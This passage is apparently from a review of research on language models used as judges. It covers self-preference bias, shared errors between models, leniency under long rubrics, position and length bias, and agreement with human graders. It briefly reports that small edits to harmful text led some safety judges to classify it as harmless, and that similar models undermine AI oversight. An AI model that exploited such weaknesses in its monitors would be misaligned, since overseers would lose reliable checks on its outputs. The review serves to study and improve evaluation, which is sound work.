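| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
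| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the different weights are clearly a matter of taste. Misreadings and gaps in knowledge are mistakes, which a discussion can correct. Disagreements over what to expect from a technique also have a right answer, though nobody may learn it until someone runs the experiment. So as far as the categories can be trusted, most of these disagreements weren't about taste alone.

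Simple errors in the labels don't explain the models' low scores either. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that the labels and the other researchers' scores are equally accurate and err independently. Agreement of 77% would then mean that the labels are right about 87% of the time. A model that matches 60% of such labels would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time, which is still poor. However, this calculation doesn't rule out the possibility that researchers who trained in the same small community share tastes that have little to do with quality.

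The best evidence that the models' taste differs from the researchers' comes from a follow-up in which Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely tracked their judgments of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those judgments were barely related to the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with the models' own preferences.

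The models could apparently detect novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it little or no weight. If Opus 4.8 had always chosen the proposal it considered more novel, it would probably have beaten its actual score of 55%. I wouldn't rely heavily on this, because Baig and colleagues found the pattern afterwards in the same 92 pairs, and the few researchers who supplied most of the labels may be unusually fond of novelty. It would be easy to test on new pairs by telling the judge how much weight to give each quality.

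The SoundnessBench results are harder to explain by differences in taste. People can reasonably differ over how much novelty matters, but a plan that tests a model on its own training data is flawed regardless of taste. Ho and colleagues also inserted known flaws into proposals, and they count the results as evidence that the models' optimism is a real weakness. Taste may still influence a judge's threshold for how many flaws make a plan unsound. But a stricter threshold didn't reliably help the models tell good plans from bad ones. Six of the twelve improved, and the rest stayed level or got worse.

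Another way to separate the two explanations is to measure results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted their outcomes, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. Efficiency meant how little computing an entrant needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

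This is a much better result than any in TASTE, and it makes a general lack of research judgement less plausible, at least for the newest models. But Sherburn's experiment favoured the model in ways that judging proposals does not. The model learned from each outcome before choosing the next step, so an early misjudgement wasted only some computing, whereas a judge of proposals gives its verdict before anyone has run anything. Sherburn also had to choose problems on which progress could be scored, which is often impossible for the problems that most need expert judgement.

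The direct test would be to carry out the proposals in TASTE and see whether the ones researchers preferred turn out better. Each proposal describes a project for two people lasting about four months, so all 50 would take roughly 33 person-years. Experts would then have to judge which results were most valuable.

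## Whether capable judges grade impartially and by the stated rules

Premise 3 requires a judge to be impartial and to follow the stated rules, which the leading models in TASTE didn't always do. Researchers have paid more attention to impartiality, especially to the suspicion that models grade their own work leniently.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. A model that ranks its own answer first may be right, so measuring self-preference requires an independent assessment of quality. The studies differ mainly in where they get that assessment.

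### Early evidence of self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so they compared the judges with one another. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than Llama 2's, for example, and Llama 2 agreed, Llama 2 would give its own summaries 30%. For every pair of judges, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own summaries.

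Judges may favour their own writing because they recognise it. In one study, GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and when researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries grew as their recognition improved. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, but a judge could also favour its own summaries without recognising them, because it rates the style it writes in highly.

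### Whether more able judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on responses of nearly equal quality. The models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10, and responses within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each model then compared its own responses with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A response won only if the judge chose it both times. The bias is

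bias = how often the judge's own response wins − how often a given response wins when neither is the judge's own

A separate test measured how often each judge chose the better of two responses that were at least 2.5 points apart. These are the results for six of the models:

| Judge | Own response wins | Baseline | Bias (points) | Chooses the clearly better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
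| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 51% |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own responses and nine significantly disfavoured them. The average bias was under two points, so this study does not show that models in general prefer their own responses, but individual judges can be badly biased in either direction.

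More capable models were not fairer judges. The quality of a model's own responses had no clear relationship with its bias. Of the thirteen models that chose the clearly better response at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four disfavoured themselves by more than eight, and three fell in between. The seven weaker judges had smaller biases on average, but partly because they often reversed their verdicts when the order of the responses changed. Llama 3.2 3B looks perfectly fair in the table because it almost never picks a winner, regardless of who wrote the responses.

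The bias figures depend on which responses GPT-5 and Gemini rated equal in quality. Three experts who grouped the hardest cases by quality agreed with the two models on about 80% of pairs, so some responses rated equal may have differed in quality. Claude's apparent bias against its own responses might mean that they were slightly worse in ways the other two models did not detect.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues also say it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models' responses in both directions, so a preference for length adds as many losses as wins. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The baseline does correct for judges that contradict themselves.

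The most useful practical result may be a way to reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues asked four of the most biased judges to choose the better response on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took the majority verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

### How an uncertain judge can look biased

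Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided most arguments about quality by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. They looked only at failures and calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

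A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its ratio was about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct 95% of the time and had a ratio of 1.8. GPT-5 can have both high accuracy and a high ratio because it rarely fails a test, so it has few failures of its own to misjudge. If it passed 40% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures, its ratio would be 20, but nearly all its verdicts would still be correct.

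GPT-5's failures are probably harder to spot, which could explain at least some of this result without favouritism. An able programmer's code fails on difficult cases and for subtle reasons, while code by a small model such as Gemma 3 4B often fails obviously, so even an impartial judge would miss more of GPT-5's bugs. And if GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when writing the code, it may well make the same mistake when grading it. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratio of 20 doesn't compare failures on the same tests.

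Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own wrong answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and measured this again for the same questions.

Suppose a judge cannot solve a problem and picks an answer at random. It will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, which earlier methods would count as strong self-preference. But it will also vote for another model's wrong answer half the time. Only the difference between these two rates is evidence that the judge treats its own work differently, and here the difference is zero.

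Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. About 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The results were quite different for MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and for MMLU:

| Judge | MATH-500: votes for own wrong answer | MATH-500: excess (points) | MMLU: votes for own wrong answer | MMLU: excess (points) |
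|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | +20.0 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | +1.4 | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| Average of all 11 judges | 39.4% | +2.0 | 49.1% | +6.9 |

Only two of the 11 judges had a significant excess on the mathematics problems, compared with seven on MMLU. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that MMLU answers may contain more persuasive writing of a kind the judge learned in training, but they didn't test this. The mathematics results are also less precise because able models make few mistakes on those problems. Qwen2.5 72B's figure, for example, comes from only 20 questions.

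The control especially weakened the findings of the 2024 summarisation experiments. On both sets of news articles, GPT-4 preferred its own summary nearly half the time when GPT-5 had judged that summary worse. But it preferred other models' worse summaries about 20 percentage points more often, so if anything it judged its own summaries more harshly.

The judges' split votes are further evidence that uncertainty explains much of the effect. If a judge's votes were evenly split on its own wrong answer to a question, they were usually also evenly split on wrong answers it had not written, with a correlation of 0.85.

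The remaining excess weakens the argument from competence, because in the Qwen2.5 family it rose steadily with size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. One fairly innocent explanation is that a judge prefers its own wrong answer to other wrong answers because it still judges that answer correct. Roytburg and colleagues partly checked this by using only third-party answers that made the same mistake. The results were similar but less precise, so this misjudgment is probably not the whole explanation.

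Even an evaluator who only wants correct verdicts has reason to find out why a judge passed a wrong answer, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge was guessing, a good reference answer would probably help, but hiding the author's style would not.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Style is often a judge's only clue to who wrote an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed this clue by using ready-made text, so no model could favour its own prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 story ingredients. The models then rated these sets on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

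Seven of the ten judges rated their own sets higher than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, giving its own sets 4.88 on average and the others 3.79. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly, so its high self-rating was mostly justified. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied, average self-preference was practically zero. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but it did find large differences between judges. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, in which biases in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

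Chae and colleagues then showed a judge sets it had rated about equally, labelling each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the judge's own, and its actual source had no detectable effect. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

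The effect was weaker when the same models reviewed full research proposals. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it didn't make the models more generous on every criterion. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024, when swapping the labels on some summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

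This bias is unusually easy to avoid in ordinary evaluations, because whoever runs the evaluation can leave out the label. It is harder to avoid when a model drafts, criticises and revises a text in one conversation, because the conversation shows who wrote the draft.

### Mistakes that able models share

Using a different model as the judge prevents self-preference in the strict sense. But if the two models make the same mistakes, the judge will mark the other model's wrong answers as correct, even without any bias toward that model.

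Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because accurate models will also agree when they are right and the answer key is wrong.

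Kim and colleagues then graded each model by comparing its answers with a judge's answers instead of the key. The error in its score is

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer − share on which only the model is right

Suppose a judge solves 80 of 100 questions and marks other models' answers right when they match its own. A weaker model solves 60, including 4 that the judge gets wrong. Its answers match the judge's on the 56 questions both solve and on about 10 of the 16 both get wrong, so it scores about 66. A stronger model solves 90, including 12 that the judge gets wrong. Its answers match on 78 questions both solve and about 5 both get wrong, so it scores about 83. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in judges, which overrated weaker models, especially those related to them, and underrated stronger ones. A judge that reasons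 about the answers may do better than this mechanical comparison if it can recognise a right answer that it couldn't produce.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are that accurate models don't score highly on merely because they are both usually right. Their measure, CAPA, is

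similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option, based on the probabilities that each gives to every option. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, it is

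expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Two models that are right 80% of the time on ten-option questions should agree on about 64.4% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.38. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

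Greater ability seems to make judges somewhat less swayed by similarity, but it may also mean they share more mistakes with the models they grade. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest of those correlations, and small judges had most of the highest. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues can't say which effect is stronger for today's models, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

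One objection is that the expected agreement treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally tempting. Two independent models could share many mistakes just because some questions have an especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which partly answers the objection. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) addressed it more directly in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. For each pair among 18 models, they used the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was, then measured how much more often both models failed than that difficulty predicts. They gave easy questions more weight, since two able models that both miss an easy question probably share a blind spot. A companion measure adjusted for how tempting each wrong option was.

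Judges were more inclined to pass a model's wrong answers when they shared more failures with that model. The correlation was about 0.51 on new questions of the same kind and 0.44 on mathematics problems. When Kuai and colleagues combined several judges, giving less weight to those that shared failures with the graded model or with the other judges, accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with a simple majority vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

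Shared errors also appear outside exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of this correlation arises because every forecaster is scored against the same yes-or-no outcome. Three models that always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any real belief about the questions.

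In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a commercial "decision model" that also grades against rubrics. Each vendor's more expensive models showed the same pattern. The paper leaves the cause open. The judges may have read the rubrics too literally, for example, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case the judges were arguably grading by the stated rules and the raters were not.

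### Verdicts that don't follow from the rubric

A rubric should determine the verdict, or at least most of it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted equations that predict the overall verdict from the five scores, including equations with squares and products of the scores. They then calculated

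unexplained share = 1 − R²

where R² is the proportion of the variation in verdicts that the best equation accounts for. For GPT-4o mini, 26% was unexplained, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 45%. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without, so its verdicts had very little to do with the scores it had just given.

The judges have a partial excuse, because their instructions were to consider how much each criterion should count for the request at hand. A judge that rightly gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would look inconsistent when modelled by an equation with fixed weights. This could account for GPT-4o mini's 26%, but is unlikely to account for 90%. The judges also barely distinguished the criteria, with most correlations between criterion scores above 0.93. If scores for style and safety nearly always rise and fall together, changing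 their weights shouldn't alter the verdict much.

These judges are old or small, and newer ones do better at a simpler version of the task. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six recent judges 57 rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. One was GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis chose as its new judge. For each of 500 conversations, the judges gave a verdict on every rule and then said whether the conversation broke the rules as a whole. Their overall verdicts almost always followed from the 57 they had just given, but their verdicts on individual rules changed when they saw each rule by itself.

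### Leniency in long lists of rules

In one conversation, a parent asks a chatbot whether it is safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old who has trouble sleeping. The chatbot replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use and says it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this reply against a single rule, which allows information but not regulated advice, and found a violation. When the model judged the same reply against all 57 rules, including that one, it found no violation.

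Liao and colleagues found a significant change of this kind for between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. In nearly all cases, the judge became more lenient. Many of the largest changes involved style, such as being concise or warm, where a lenient verdict does little harm. But judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one on preventing imminent harm.

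Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its overall verdict differs from the most serious verdict it gives when given the rules one at a time. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57.

That increase overstates how much more lenient the judges become, because separate verdicts also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of checks of a single rule, and these mistakes are independent, then 57 separate checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations that break no rules. A single overall verdict that correctly finds no violation would then count as inconsistent with the separate ones. The changes on individual rules don't have this problem, so the leniency is real, but nobody established which verdicts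 were right.

Some cases are hard even for a person to judge. On their project page, Liao and colleagues describe one in which a slightly drunk passenger asks about taking over from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot urges the switch. GPT-OSS-120B rated the reply as possibly encouraging illegal behaviour when it considered only the rule on that subject, but as encouraging safe behaviour when it considered all 57 rules. Lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it, but a statute usually specifies which provision takes priority, whereas the model seems to set the priority itself without reporting it.

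Telling the judges to work through every rule in turn, instead of just asking for a verdict, reduced inconsistency in three judges, including Luna, but increased it in two, including Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its overall verdict matched the one implied by its verdicts on individual rules, and inconsistency fell from 71% to 38% on new conversations. The training changed only 3.7% of the verdicts on individual rules, so it mostly brought the overall verdicts into line with them. If the verdicts on individual rules were too strict, the training therefore makes the overall verdicts too strict as well.

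Rewriting the rules helped, even with the same Gemma model as judge. An automated procedure produced two new versions that both stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. With them, the model became consistent on 18% and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on only 4% where it had been consistent.

The simplest alternative is to show the judge one rule at a time, as Artificial Analysis does with the rubric items in AA-Briefcase. This takes more compute, because the judge has to reread the work for every item. It may also strengthen another bias. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, judges that saw one criterion at a time showed slightly more self-preference than judges that saw the whole list, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a single failure.

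## What agreement with human graders shows

An evaluator can't test a judge for every known bias. It is simpler to have people grade some of the same answers and see how often the judge agrees with them. Premise 4 is that such comparisons confirm that capable models judge well.

### The original result

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this premise. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and either picked the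 better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

For the first question in each conversation, the rates of agreement were:

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 50% |

It is fair to conclude that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the table doesn't show that GPT-4 did better. The four-point difference is about what chance could produce with this many votes. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, two people agreed slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a person did (66%).

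A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are at grading. If each person independently picks the more popular answer in a pair 89.4% of the time, two people will agree on about 81% of pairs. A judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with a given person on 89.4%.

Agreement between GPT-4 and people also rose with the gap in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for models that were far apart. Someone comparing two versions of a good chatbot should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%.

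High overall agreement can also hide a specific weakness. In a separate test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 had its own separately generated answer as a reference, the method that Lin and colleagues later studied.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders will agree on some answers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

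The expected agreement is the share of answers to which the judge gives a label times the share to which the person gives it, summed over all labels. If the judge and the person each use two labels equally often, this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

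If the judge and the person each pass 90% of the answers, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Lenient judges benefit most when agreement isn't corrected for chance. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback were valid, a judge with those rates would agree with the correct labels about 89% of the time, but its kappa would be about 0.25. A judge that accepted everything would reach 90% agreement with a kappa of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected the largest share of valid feedback. AICET concludes that a high ranking for writing answers doesn't predict good judgment.

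Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. A judge that gives correct verdicts on 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are wrong, but about 0.43 when only 5% are. So no single value of kappa shows that a judge is good enough. Reporting the true and false acceptance rates separately avoids this problem, as long as the answers are about equally hard to judge.

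### Twenty-one judges on three tests

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes compared 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs of right and wrong answers from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the newer judges might do better in ordinary use.

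These are the results for six of the judges on the first two tests:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
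| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 69.6% | 0.37 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than percentage agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and argue that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Ties almost certainly explain the part of the gap that the correction for chance can't. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511 imply an expected agreement of about 69%, but three equally common labels (first answer, second answer and tie) would give only 33%. At 33%, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement on all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

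About half of Gemini's gap comes from putting the ties back, which lowers agreement from 85% to 67%, and the rest comes from correcting for chance. If there were no ties and the two remaining labels were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Norman and colleagues are right to warn against relying on the 85%, but besides accounting for chance, readers also need to check whether ties were excluded.

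The JudgeBench figures have a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. None of the correct labels in JudgeBench is a tie. If the two labels are equally common, Gemini's 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.84. The two numbers would be consistent if the agreement figure excluded the pairs Gemini called ties, perhaps 5% of the total, although this would depart from the paper's stated definition.

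### Preference and correctness

The 21 judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which were released over almost two years, had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, and 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

This is good evidence for part of the argument from competence. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, newer and more capable models usually judge much better. The best were right about 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. (Tan and colleagues reported a lower score for GPT-4o in 2024, but they required the right verdict with the answers in both orders.) Some of the improvement could come from contamination, because JudgeBench has been public since 2024.

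Judges' scores on MT-Bench have probably improved so little because its labels are individual people's preferences. Two people agree 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and most of the judges roughly match that. By the same rough conversion, the original GPT-4 had a kappa of about 0.49 in 2023, slightly above GPT-5.4's, though the two studies collected verdicts differently. Once a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, greater capability can't raise its score by much. MT-Bench is therefore a poor test for choosing among today's best models.

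The rankings also changed a lot between tests. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three tests.

Some of this movement in rank is noise. The kappas of the judges ranked fifth and 17th on MT-Bench differ by only 0.035, and each has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. But Llama's 66% on JudgeBench is far below the leaders' scores, and an evaluator could not have predicted that from its MT-Bench result. Evaluators who need a model to judge correctness should therefore test how well it does so.

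### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias using pairs of very similar answers, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time and favored the first answer in 30% of cases. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases.

The best models now change their verdicts much less often when the order of the two answers is swapped, though most pairs in the newer tests also differ more in quality. In the experiments by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and Opus 4.6's on 3.8%. On JudgeBench, both rates were about 2%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench.

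Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave very consistent verdicts when retested but clearly favored one position. Qwen had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge (0.992) and the largest position bias (0.192). The stated measure of bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. But swapping the order of the answers changed Qwen's verdict on only 18.9% of pairs, which would normally move the first answer's share at most 9.5 points from 50%. The published figure may therefore be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice as large. The same judges would be the most biased under either measure.

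MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen (18.1%), but its bias was only 0.020 because its changes mostly cancelled out. If an evaluator always puts the same system's answers first, Qwen's bias will distort the comparison, while MiniMax's changes will mostly average out. Judging every pair in both orders corrects for Qwen's bias, but it takes twice as many judgments and doesn't show which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict.

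These judges ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that in the worst case they were "almost arbitrary". The two results are compatible, because a judge may repeat only 70% of its verdicts at higher temperatures, according to evidence cited by Norman and colleagues. A numerical score can also change in more ways than a choice between two answers.

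The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is less clear. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers, each with a reworded copy of a list it already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Among the 21 newer judges, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was never above 0.011. Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem has shrunk, at least with their prompt.

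A correlation between answer length and score is a weak test of length bias, because longer answers may be better and a fair judge would then score them higher. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared answers with expanded versions of them. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All five judges also had a style preference, mostly for formatted text over plain prose, that was much larger than their position bias. People may share these preferences, so a judge could have them and still agree well with human graders.

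### What a comparison with people leaves untested

Chehbouni and colleagues examine four assumptions behind the use of model judges. Agreement with people is direct evidence for only one of them, that models can stand in for human judgment. In measurement theory, such agreement is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gives similar results to an established one. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the established measure, human grading, is often poor itself.

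Their example is SummEval, a set of summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original human graders rated five summaries side by side, each from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. Later studies compared judges with those ratings but gave the judges different instructions. One used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency, one used a scale from 1 to 100, and another gave no definition. Such changes should usually lower agreement, so a judge that still agrees well presumably measures something that people care about. But it is hard to say whether that is fluency or a more general impression of quality.

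The second assumption is that models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that being able to do a task implies being able to judge it. They also point out that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Judges give plausible explanations for their verdicts, but the studies that recommend such explanations didn't check whether they reflect how the judge reached the verdict. In work that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, small changes to harmful text led some safety judges to classify up to 100% of it as harmless. That is a worst case with older judges, but some quick judges were still easy to manipulate in 2026. Comparing judges with people on ordinary answers wouldn't detect this vulnerability, because nobody wrote those answers to fool the judge.

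The third assumption is that model judges scale. Developers use them to produce training data, to reward models during training and to test the result. If the model that wrote the training data is closely related to the judge, the judge may favor the trained model, a problem researchers call preference leakage. Training against a judge also changes the model's answers, so a judge that agreed with people on the old answers may not agree with them on the new ones. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving a different judge, or some human graders, for the final test.

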